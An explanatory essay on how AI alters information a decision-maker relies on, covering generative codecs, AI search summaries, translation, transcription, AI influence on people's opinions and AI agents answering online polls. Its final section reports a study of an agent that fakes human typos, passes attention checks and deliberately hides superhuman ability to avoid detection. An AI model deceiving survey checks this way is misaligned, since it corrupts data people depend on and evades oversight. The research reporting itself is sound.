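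Newer codecs still have this problem two years after that study. The review *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026) says that reconstructed images can look perfectly realistic and still differ substantially from the original, and that at extremely low rates the decoder invents entire large structures. The review's example of such a rate is 0.01 bits per pixel, which would compress a 12-megapixel photo to 15 kilobytes.

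Small print is especially vulnerable. In *TextBoost* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026), software reads the small text before compression and sends the words alongside the picture, which adds very few bits. The decoder then uses the words to guide how it redraws the letters. This raised a standard score for how well a program could read the text afterwards by up to 60.6%. The method probably helps in most cases, but it moves the risk to the sending end. If the software there mistakes the 8 on the keeper's staff for a 3, it will steer the decoder towards drawing a clear 3.

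Learned compression can also mislead tools for spotting fakes. *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024) found that detectors could mistake genuine pictures for manipulated ones because of traces left by JPEG AI, especially at stronger compression. Adding JPEG AI pictures to a detector's training data seemed to help.

### Speech with the wrong words

Uncompressed speech sampled 16,000 times a second at 16 bits per sample takes 256,000 bits per second. Satellite and underwater links may offer a few hundred. In *Optimising Neural Speech Codecs for 300 bps Communication Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared codecs built for such links on recordings of people reading books aloud. They used a speech-recognition program to count wrong words, and listeners rated the sound from 1 to 5.

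| Version of the recording | Bits per second | Listeners' rating | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 4.19 | 1.50% |
| SAC | 525 | 4.31 | 2.00% |
| StableCodec | 400 | 4.41 | 4.88% |
| SemantiCodec | 312.5 | 3.02 | 22.7% |
| ClariCodec | 300 | 4.06 | 3.55% |

StableCodec's version sounded better to listeners than the real recording, but it had more than three times as many wrong words. The ratings come from only 20 sentences, each heard by five people, so small differences between them mean little. The recognition program also makes mistakes, as the 1.50% for the original shows. Even so, a pleasant, clear voice did not guarantee the right words. ClariCodec, the team's own system, did comparatively well because its training rewarded speech that a recognition program transcribed much as it did the original. A different recognition program counted the errors. Before that training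 step, ClariCodec got 4.64% of words wrong.

Yi and Kim (2026), in *From Hallucination to Articulation*, call the underlying fault phoneme hallucination, in which the decoder has too little information to determine the right speech sound and produces a clean but wrong one. An older codec would have crackled at that point. The fault also matters at rates less extreme than 300 bits per second. In *NanoCodec* (2025), cutting one codec from 1,780 to 800 bits per second raised the share of wrong characters in the transcript from 2.4% to 6.5%, while sound quality suffered comparatively little.

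Calls at normal rates have a related weakness. When packets go missing, the receiving phone has to fill the gap. Opus, an audio codec common in internet calls, used hand-tuned rules for this and has also offered a neural network since version 1.5. Both methods extend the speech with "plausible audio". According to the Opus (2025) notes for version 1.6, another neural feature takes speech that contains only frequencies below 8 kHz and generates those from 8 to 20 kHz without extra information from the sender. This makes the voice sound fuller, but the software is guessing all the frequencies it adds.

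The guess rarely changes a word when the gap is very short. Longer gaps lead to more changed words, and models differ widely in how well they fill them. *UniPASE* (2026) started from recordings with gaps in which a speech recognition program got 18.10% of the words wrong. The paper's own model reduced this to 13.55%, while a rival raised it to 31.46%. That model works on finished recordings, not live calls. Its gain presumably comes from context, which often leaves only one likely word. A number has no such context. If the keeper says "forty-one point eight" and the last word is lost, any of the ten digits would sound equally natural.

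Alternatively, the sender can embed a very compact copy of the speech in the stream. Valin and Buethe (2026) propose this method, called deep redundancy, as an internet standard in *Deep Audio Redundancy (DRED) Extension for the Opus Codec*, which was still a draft in June 2026. A neural network still has to rebuild the missing sound, but it uses information about what the keeper really said. In *Support for newer features of Opus audio codec*, Kat (2026) asked whether the neural additions would come to WebRTC, the code behind calls in web browsers, and a developer replied that there were no immediate plans. So the existence of these additions doesn't mean that most browser calls use them. Calling apps can add their own models, though, and listeners can't easily find out whether they have.

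### Why realistic output costs accuracy

Better training can reduce these errors, but some of them follow from the demand that the output look or sound real. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, put this into a formula. Let X be the original and X̂ the version that the receiver rebuilds. Then

R(D,P) = min I(X;X̂), subject to E[Δ(X,X̂)] ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P.

R is the smallest number of bits that meets the conditions. Δ measures how far a rebuilt version is from its own original, and D is the maximum acceptable average error. The last condition, for realism, compares the whole population of rebuilt versions with the whole population of originals, and P is the maximum acceptable difference between them. If P is zero, the two populations are statistically identical, so nobody who sees only the output can tell that it has been through a codec. Blau and Michaeli prove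 that, for nearly any measure of error, increasing realism eventually requires either more bits or more error.

The simplest case is the one in which no bits arrive at all. Suppose reservoir levels average 40 metres, with a standard deviation σ of 3 metres. The link to one dam fails, and a program has to report something. If it always reports a number c, its average squared error is

E[(X − c)²] = σ² + (40 − c)².

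This is smallest at c = 40, where it equals σ², or 9. But a dashboard on which every silent dam reads exactly 40.0 looks odd. To look real, the program can draw a fresh level X′ at random from past levels. X and X′ then vary independently around the same average, so

E[(X − X′)²] = σ² + σ² = 2σ² = 18.

The report now has twice the error, but it is more convincing. It contains no information about the dam, yet across many dams, its figures have exactly the same spread as true figures would.

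The same reasoning works when some bits do arrive. They narrow down the possible levels to a smaller spread with variance v. Reporting the middle of that spread gives an error of v, while drawing a realistic level from it gives 2v. Blau and Michaeli show that perfect realism never has to cost more than this doubling, and often costs less. With formulas from Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, one can work out the squared errors for a long list of independent reservoirs whose levels follow a bell curve:

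| Bits per reading | Least possible error | Each reading realistic on its own | Whole list realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 11.5 | 15.7 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.41 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The last column assumes that the sender and receiver share no random numbers. At three bits per reading, even a doubled error is small, so realism is rarely a concern in a large, lightly compressed photo. Near zero bits, the program supplies almost everything that makes the output look real.

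Realistic output at a low bit rate hides how little information got through, since even a crisp digit can be invented. Automatic quality scores can also fail to detect this. *Are These Even Words?* (2025) reports that one such score was consistently high for generated speech that was complete gibberish.

The theory applies to averages and doesn't imply that a realistic message must be wrong about what matters. An engineer can use the few available bits for the words and let the decoder invent the tone of voice, roughly as ClariCodec's training does. The minister needs to know how many bits crossed the narrowest point of the path and what they described. She can't learn this from the size of the file on her computer, because a program can save an invented picture as a file of any size.

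### YouTube's changes to Shorts

A website that hosts a video can alter it after the upload, when its creator no longer has reason to check it. In 2025 YouTube did this to some Shorts, its short vertical videos. PPC Land's *YouTube secretly uses AI to enhance videos without creator consent* traces complaints back to at least June. The musician Rick Beato thought a clip of one of his interviews looked filtered, according to TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning*. TechSpot's *YouTube confirms AI alterations to Shorts, raising concerns among creators* reports that others noticed unnaturally smooth skin, exaggerated folds in clothing and occasionally a warped ear. They usually had to compare two copies side by side to see the changes.

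Rene Ritchie, who works with video makers for YouTube, confirmed that the company had experimented with using machine learning to unblur, denoise and clarify selected Shorts. "No GenAI, no upscaling," he wrote in a statement quoted in Digital Camera World's *YouTube admits to applying AI processing*, and he compared the process to what a modern smartphone does. If that is accurate, YouTube wasn't using a generative model to redraw faces. But a network that removes blur still has to estimate what the sharp version looked like, based on what it learned from other videos. If the result is a warped ear, the process has changed the video's content, even without generative AI.

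Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts* points out that YouTube routinely recompresses every upload for different screens and connections. Creators expect that, but YouTube didn't ask them before altering their Shorts with machine learning, and Android Authority noted that they couldn't turn the processing off at the time. TechRadar reports that after weeks of criticism, YouTube said it was building an opt-out.

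Koskie (2025), in *YouTube’s AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated*, adds that viewers did not know about the editing either. An opt-out for video makers does little for viewers. If a keeper's film of a spillway reached the minister as a Short, the opt-out would help her only if the keeper knew about the editing and she knew whether he had opted out.

### What to ask for

The minister can avoid most of these problems by asking the keeper for the original file in a lossless format. Lossless compression restores every bit, even if a learned model does the compressing. The model assigns a probability to each possible next reading, and the program uses fewer bits for likelier readings. A reading with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. A poor model makes the file longer but doesn't change the restored readings.

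Lossless files are larger. In Hofer and Böhme's example with the altered digits, the lossless picture took 4.1 megabytes and the two compressed ones about 0.16 each. Lossless video is too large for most links, so for film she may have to accept a conventional codec at a generous bit rate, whose failures tend to be visible. The country's 384,000 daily gauge readings, at four bytes each, come to about 1.5 megabytes, less than that one lossless picture, so no one needs to send them through a codec that fills in missing detail with guesses.

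Next, the keeper should send the file with end-to-end encryption, which protects it between the two phones but not on a phone that someone has already taken over. The keeper should send it as a document, because the photo button in many apps shrinks the picture first.

Finally, he can compute the file's hash and give it to her by another route, for instance by reading its 64 characters over the telephone, so that she can compare it with the hash of the file she received. The telephone may well use a neural codec, but if the codec changes a character, the hashes won't match and the keeper will just have to read it out again. An altered file would pass only if an error on the line produced that file's exact hash, which won't happen by accident. It could happen on purpose if the same system controlled both routes and could imitate the keeper's voice, so the second route should belong to somebody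 else.

The hash can help detect only changes made after the keeper computed it, so anything the camera added earlier goes undetected. It also can't be used to check a copy from a video site, because even routine compression changes the hash. To use the hash, she would need the file that the keeper uploaded.

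## Search, summaries and translation

The minister knew to ask for the photograph of the staff, but most of what she needs is in documents she has never heard of. Suppose every dam keeper writes a note after each shift, in whichever of the country's languages he speaks, and every note reaches the ministry's archive intact and signed. She can't read them all, so she types "Did any dam have problems this week?" into a search box and reads the answer at the top of the page. What she learns depends on which notes the software finds and how it words them, even though nobody has altered the notes themselves.

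People come across AI answers in search engines without looking for them. ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026) reports on a Reuters Institute survey of 18,921 people in nine countries. Only 8% used generative AI for news each week, but 57% had encountered AI in a search engine in the previous week.

### From question to answer

In most products, a language model first turns the question into search queries. Google's version, which the company calls query fan-out, sends several at once. If the minister asks about "problems" at dams, the model might search for "spillway fault", "gate failure" and "gauge alarm". Suppose one keeper has written that brown water is seeping out at the foot of his dam, which can mean that the water is carrying away the dam's soil. None of those queries mentions seepage, so the search may miss his report. The minister usually sees only the question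 she typed, not the queries.

The system then retrieves passages that seem to match. A neural retriever converts the query and every passage into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and its training has arranged them so that texts about similar things get similar lists. If **q** is the list for the query and **d** the list for a passage, a common score is

s(q,d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lower the more they diverge. The system keeps the highest-scoring passages, perhaps fifty. This can rescue a note, because a query about leaks may well find "seeping" without any word in common. But "the gate is open" and "the gate is not open" are about the same thing, and their scores can be very close. The software also usually cuts long documents into passages beforehand, so "all gates normal" may come back without the next line, where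 the keeper adds that gate 3 jammed at six o'clock. A true note in fifty-first place disappears.

A slower model compares the query with each remaining passage and keeps the best few. If rewriting, retrieval and ranking each independently keep a relevant note 90% of the time, the note has a 0.9³, or 73%, chance of reaching the model that writes the answer. If ten dams were in trouble, the minister would hear of about seven on average, and the answer would look as complete as one that covered all ten.

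Learned ranking may also favour text that other models wrote. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2024), Dai and colleagues had language models paraphrase human passages and mixed both versions in one collection. Neural retrievers tended to rank the paraphrases higher, but keyword methods did not. One explanation is that neural retrievers are built from language models and give higher scores to predictable wording. The experiments used public test collections and models from 2023, so they don't show how any search engine ranks pages today. But if the archive holds both a keeper's rough note and an AI-written digest of it, the digest and any mistakes in it could come up first.

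Outsiders can observe only part of this selection. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches on Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its links, appeared for 65% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others. Of the websites that the Overviews cited, 29.8% did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. A reader who checks an Overview against the links below it is therefore partly comparing two different selections. By most of the study's measures, the cited sites were more credible than the first page as a whole, but not more credible than its top three links.

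At earlier stages, a true document can get lost or lose its context. A model that summarises the document can also change its meaning. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, includes an example. Radio France asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini's answer presented jokes from a satirical radio programme as reporting and changed the wording of a quotation. Listeners would probably have recognised the programme as comedy, but the summary dropped the tone. A summary can drop a keeper's "probably" or "as of Tuesday" just as easily.

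The answer also cited a link for the Radio France material, but it led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information. A reader may take the presence of a link as evidence. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* describes a test by Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, who asked seven chatbots for Québec's main news every day for a month. They gave him 839 links. Only 311 led to an actual article, and 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary, or about one in six of all the links. Local news in one province is a hard test, and products built around a search engine can do much better.

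### Tests of accuracy

For the EBU study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers to 30 questions about the news. The free versions of four assistants gave the answers, in 14 languages, in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant fault in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem. In 31% of answers, the sources were missing, were wrong or did not support the text. The journalists also found significant inaccuracies in 20% of answers, and 14% lacked context that a reader needed.

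Gemini raised the overall figure, with significant faults in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the figure would have been about 34%. The test differed from ordinary use because the questions told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The broadcasters, who want regulators to act, were also grading how other companies' products treated their work. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant faults had fallen from 51% to 37% since a first round published in February 2025.

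Faults were more common where the facts were changing. 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant fault other than in sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. News of a flood would be more like the earthquake question, because the facts would keep changing.

The EBU does not seem to have repeated the study in 2026. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the 45% figure when reporting the EBU's appeal to regulators. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership research body, presented a replication in January 2026 with similar results. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026)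 reports that, in more recent audits, chatbots could get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement.

In a newer study of Google's Overviews, Xu and colleagues split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and used software to compare each claim with the cited pages. The pages supported 89% of the claims. Another 7.0% appeared in none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with each other. The software did not read social media or video pages. If those pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11% to about 5.3%. An average Overview contains about 13 claims, so even the lower share means roughly one unsupported claim in every one or two Overviews. Such a claim may be true, but the reader can't confirm it from the cited pages.

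AI has also changed news alerts and headlines, which are often the only part of a story people read. In December 2024 the BBC complained that Apple's iPhone software had combined several of its news alerts into one, which falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this, but the alert carried its name. Apple switched the feature off for news apps the next month and later brought it back as an option with a warning. A year after the BBC's complaint, The Verge found that Google was replacing publishers' headlines with AI-written ones in Discover, its phone news feed. One of these stated that the price of a games console had been revealed, although the article explained that it hadn't. Google first called this a small experiment, but in January 2026 it called it a feature.

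### Opening the source

The minister could have caught most of these faults by reading the source. People say they do this fairly often. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of those surveyed said they consistently click through from AI search answers. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a British survey by the polling company Ipsos in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click on the links. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, 42% of chatbot users always or often click through, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives the figure as 4%, but this is a share of all respondents, only about one in ten of whom gets news from chatbots.

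Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed the browsing of 900 American adults through March 2025. On pages with an AI Overview, people clicked one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits and an ordinary result in 8%. On pages without an Overview, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. The 1% is approximate because the team collected the Overviews some weeks after the searches and counted at most three sources in each.

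An experiment by Agarwal (2026) showed that the Overviews themselves make people less likely to check. A browser extension removed the Overviews for one of two randomly assigned groups being compared, which ruled out the possibility that people clicked less because they had asked easier questions. More than 1,000 people took part for two weeks, according to ProMarket. When an Overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8%, and searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5%.

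A reader who clicks through can still be misled if the page has changed. Xu and colleagues found that pages supported only 48% of claims in the climate category, largely because the claims were weather forecasts and the researchers' software reached the pages hours or days later. Google may have reported the temperature correctly at the time. The minister would have the same problem if she waited until noon to check a nine o'clock answer against a live page of river levels, so she needs a dated copy of the source.

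### Searching by fixed rules

Opening the cited notes tells her nothing about the seepage note that the system never retrieved. To look for it, she can use a keyword index, which lists the documents that contain each word. A classic rule ranks the matches by adding up a weight for every word they share with the query:

weight = log₂(N/n),

where N is the number of documents and n the number that contain the word. If 3,900 of 4,000 notes contain "water", that word adds only 0.04. If four contain "seepage", it adds about 10. Anyone with the same notes and the same rule will get the same list, so an outside engineer can repeat the search. The minister can also ask for every note that contains "seepage" instead of the best few, which leaves no ranking to distort.

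The index matches only the words she enters, so it would miss notes where the keeper wrote "wet patch" or misspelled the word, and every note in another language. She would need engineers to draw up a list of terms for each language. A sensible compromise is to run both kinds of search and read the notes that only one of them found.

Library catalogues avoid the vocabulary problem because cataloguers assign subjects from a controlled list, so a study of seepage appears under that heading whatever its title. This helps her with a dam's history, but not with last night's notes. Catalogues aren't necessarily free of AI either. Germany's national library, for example, uses software to assign subjects to part of its collection.

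### Fluent mistakes

One of the keepers writes in French, which the minister can't read. His note for Tuesday says *Plus d'eau dans la galerie*. The gallery is an inspection tunnel inside the dam. The sentence can mean either "No more water in the gallery" or "More water in the gallery", and the second may be an emergency. French speakers usually pronounce the final *s* of *plus* when it means "more" and leave it silent when it means "no more". The two meanings are written the same way, and a translation program normally gives only one of them.

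A reader who doesn't know the source language can judge a translation only by its grammar and whether it makes sense. Older translation programs tended to produce clumsy sentences where they had trouble, which gave the reader some warning. Neural systems learn to write likely sentences in the target language, so a wrong translation can read as smoothly as a right one, much as a neural speech codec can pronounce the wrong word clearly.

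The accuracy of machine translation depends heavily on the language. Brewster and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT, Google Translate and professional translators on the instructions a hospital gives families when a child goes home. For Spanish and Portuguese, the programs came close to the professionals. For Haitian Creole, reviewers found errors that could matter to the child's health in 33.3% of their assessments of ChatGPT's translations, 23.3% for Google Translate and 8.3% for the professionals. Newer models have probably improved, but languages with little written text to train on remain harder to translate.

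Transcripts can contain sentences that nobody spoke. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) documented this in the 2023 version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program. The recordings included people with aphasia, a language disorder that can cause long pauses. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or whole sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for instance because they added violence or false statements about people. Inventions were more likely in recordings with more silence. Whisper predicts each word from the sound and the preceding words, so when there is no speech to transcribe, it can continue from the words alone.

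Later systems make fewer mistakes overall. On a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a later version of Whisper, large-v3, got about 7.4% of words wrong on average, while Nvidia's Canary-Qwen, a leading open model in mid-2025, got about 5.6%. But a misheard "the" counts the same in these averages as a word in an invented sentence, so they don't measure how often a system still invents text. If a keeper phones in his report, the ministry should keep the recording, and someone should check it against any alarming passage in the transcript and any words that appear where he paused.

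### Checking a translation

Keeping the original beside the translation takes almost no effort. The minister can then compare names, dates and figures even in a language she can't read, provided she knows that a French keeper writes 41.8 metres as 41,8. Only someone who reads the language can find a missing "not", and they need the original to do it.

A second translator, working from the French without seeing the first version, gives her a better chance of catching an error. If one writes "more water" and the other "no more water", she knows which phrase to check. If both write "no more water", they may still have made the same mistake, which is more likely when both are models trained on similar text. Translating everything twice would be expensive, but she can request a second translation only for notes that affect a decision.

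Back-translation is cheaper and doesn't require anyone who knows French. A program translates the English back into French, and she compares the result with the original. Suppose the keeper wrote *Plus d'eau dans la galerie*, meaning "more water", and the program translated it as "No more water in the gallery". Translating that back into French gives his exact words, so the comparison shows no error even though the English says the opposite of what he meant.

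This can happen without any ambiguity in the original. Write *f* for the translation into English, *g* for the translation back, and *x* for the original note. Back-translation tests whether

g(f(x)) = x.

That shows only that *g* undoes *f*. If a model confuses the words for "upstream" and "downstream", it may swap them when translating into English and again when translating back, and every note will pass. Using the same model in both directions makes this more likely, because the same mistake about a word can affect both translations. Using a different model to translate back would expose some of these errors, though not the one in the gallery. The test can also fail a good translation if translating back introduces the mistake.

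Experiments suggest that back-translation is useful but makes people overconfident. Mehandru and colleagues (2023) found that it helped doctors notice dangerous errors in machine-translated patient instructions that an automatic quality score often missed. Zouhar and colleagues (2021) found that it gave people writing in a language they didn't know more confidence in their translations but did not improve the translations.

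Some misunderstandings survive a correct translation. The keeper may call a reservoir full when it reaches its normal upper level, while the minister takes "full" to mean that it is about to overflow. People usually discover such differences by questioning each other. In *Filter Babel*, Sarkar (2026) imagines a future in which AI translates between people who have so little experience in common that they no longer mean the same things by their words. They would keep talking without noticing that they had stopped understanding each other. This is a thought experiment without measurements, and its scenario is far more extreme than a ministry's, but the confusion over "full" is a small example of the same problem.

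The minister would not necessarily be better informed without AI. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and the news-rating company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots challenged the false claims more often. With an ordinary list of links, readers have to check the claims themselves. Without machine translation, the French note would probably have stayed unread until a translator got to it. A translation with even a tenth of its sentences wrong is a poor basis for opening a spillway, but it is good enough to show the minister that something about water in a gallery needs attention. She can then have a French speaker ring the keeper and ask whether he meant more water or none.

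## Human sources who themselves rely on AI

When the French speaker rings, the keeper tells her that there was more water in the gallery. He walked down the tunnel and looked at the floor himself, but AI may still have shaped his report, so it may not solve the minister's problem. The report combines what he observed, the words he puts it in, and what he concludes, for instance that a little extra water is normal after a week of rain. He may have let his phone write the note and asked a chatbot whether to worry. AI can supply all of the wording, but it usually shifts a conclusion only partly and affects the observation least.

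### Wording

A good deal of published wording already comes from AI. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, used Pangram, a commercial AI-writing detector, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The combined share was 1.7% at papers with a print circulation above 100,000, 9.3% at smaller ones, and 31% for articles in languages other than English. At three leading national papers, Pangram flagged about 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles. Politicians, executives and scientists writing as guests used AI far more than the papers' regular columnists.

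Readers seldom learn of this. The team read 200 flagged articles from different newspapers and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. In another manual check, 41 of 100 articles labelled AI-generated contained at least one invented claim, such as a made-up quotation, compared with 5 of 100 labelled human. AI may not explain the whole difference, since a newspaper that publishes AI text unchecked may be careless in other ways.

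These figures depend on the detector, and some of the study's authors work for the company that makes it. It seems to rarely mislabel human writing, since it flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when ChatGPT had barely appeared. But only 78% of the articles it labeled "AI-generated" got the same label from a rival detector. The "mixed" label also covers both articles where AI tidied the grammar and articles where it wrote half the text.

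A reporter can pass on AI wording without knowing it. Russell and colleagues found a *Calexico Chronicle* article that the reporter had apparently written herself, except for an AI-generated quotation that the source had probably sent her. Scientists also write with AI. *An Introduction to Generative Artificial Intelligence for Academics* cites a study that found signs of AI in 9% to 22% of preprints, papers that scientists post before peer review.

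None of this has to mislead the minister if the writer checks that the text says what he meant. But *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes a subtler effect, in which AI help changes how readers see the writer and his opinion. If AI makes a frightened keeper's note calm and well organised, he may seem less frightened than he is.

Phoning him avoids this, although AI can also influence how people speak. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve". The latest version of the study covers 737,083 hours of unscripted conversation. The team estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining usage data for other words that had followed a similar trend before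 its release. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above that estimate a year or so after the release. It later fell below the estimate, perhaps because people began to associate the word with AI.

The same team had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that secretly favoured one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

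*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a more moderate rise in AI-favoured words in unscripted speech, with no significant increase for "delve", and noted that many of these words were spreading before ChatGPT. Even a large rise would reveal little about belief, because people can pick up "delve" from a colleague without ever using a chatbot, or adopt a chatbot's opinion and express it in their own words.

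### Conclusions

Experiments on opinion give more direct evidence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. Both their posts and their answers to a later survey moved towards that side.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in two experiments with 2,582 people in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of its bias. Digital Watch's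 *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, and that warning people before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, if the summary in Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* is right. The researchers deliberately biased the assistant and measured opinions soon after the writing, so the results don't show how biased ordinary assistants are or how long the change lasts.

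*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. People writing with AI suggestions spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and extending what the assistant offers. This could affect the facts the keeper reports as well as his opinions. If he types "Water in the gallery" and his phone offers "remains within normal limits", he starts to consider whether that is true and may forget to mention that the water was brown.

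People can also stay biased after an AI stops helping them. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a set of experiments from 2023, people classified tissue samples in a simulated diagnosis with help from a biased AI, and they kept making its errors after the help stopped. Warnings do reduce this inherited bias in some settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that they worked in a similar task, perhaps because participants could check each recommendation against a picture. People writing about the death penalty have no comparable check. Suspicion can help too. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 people, a chatbot persuaded participants less if they thought it was politically biased.

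Experts may not need AI to reach a sound conclusion. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared teams that judged whether social science results were reproducible. Teams with AI help did no better than those without. Dam safety is a different subject, but the minister could reasonably ask her engineers to write down their own view before they consult a chatbot, if they can still form one unaided.

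### Observations

AI can influence the keeper's opinions more easily than what he sees with his own eyes. But if he watched the gallery on a monitor, "I saw no water" describes a processed picture, with all the weaknesses of cameras and codecs. Software that schedules his inspections also decides where he looks, so he may honestly report that one gallery is dry while the next one floods.

AI can bias perception itself to some extent. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people who worked with a biased algorithm became more biased in their own judgements. They believed that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally. So the minister can't find out whether AI has influenced the keeper by asking him. Still, the keeper is much less likely to be wrong about whether his boots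 got wet than about a fine visual judgement.

### Influence and control

A witness whom AI has influenced can still be a good source. One way to measure how good is to compare how often he reports water when it is there and when it isn't:

P(report | water) / P(report | no water).

Suppose that, without an assistant, he reports 90% of leaks and raises a false alarm on 5% of days without one. His report is then 18 times as likely on a day with a leak as on a day without one. Now suppose an assistant nudges him towards reassuring phrases, so that he reports only 70% of leaks. The ratio falls to 14, so his report is still strong evidence. The harm is that he now fails to report 30% of leaks instead of 10%.

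If the AI controlled the keeper, it would determine his report whatever the water did. The ratio of the two probabilities would then be 1, and the minister would learn nothing about the gallery from him. The assistant in the writing experiments had influence rather than control, because opinions moved only part of the way towards its position. A keeper who pastes in a chatbot's note without reading it is much closer to being controlled.

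A weak influence becomes more serious when many people share it. If the minister questions a hundred keepers, their individual errors will partly cancel out, but a bias they all get from the same assistant will remain, however many she asks. If the adviser's own company makes that assistant, she has also lost the separation between the keepers and the adviser.

### Polls that AI can answer

The answers to an online poll may not come from people. If the minister used a poll to find out whether people living below a dam would obey an order to leave, an AI agent like the one Westwood (2025) built in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* could answer it. The agent gives itself an age, income, education and home state, remembers its earlier answers and types with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant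 to catch careless people and simple bots. When a question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. It declined 97.7% of tasks that would have revealed superhuman ability, such as quoting the Constitution exactly.

A close poll needs few false answers to change its result. If one side leads by a share *m* among *n* people, and someone adds *k* false answers for the other side, the lead becomes

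(mn − k) / (n + k),

which is negative once *k* exceeds *mn*. A one-point lead among 1,600 people therefore disappears with 16 false answers and reverses with 17. Westwood took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign, with about 1,600 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. Between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

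Westwood's study, published in PNAS, shows what an agent could do once inside a poll. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that answering a survey from a link is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that tracks devices and past behaviour. PNAS rejected their reply. One of the group works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it.

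Estimates of how often AI agents take part in online surveys vary. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve suppliers, but 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders could not test Prolific's detection tool.

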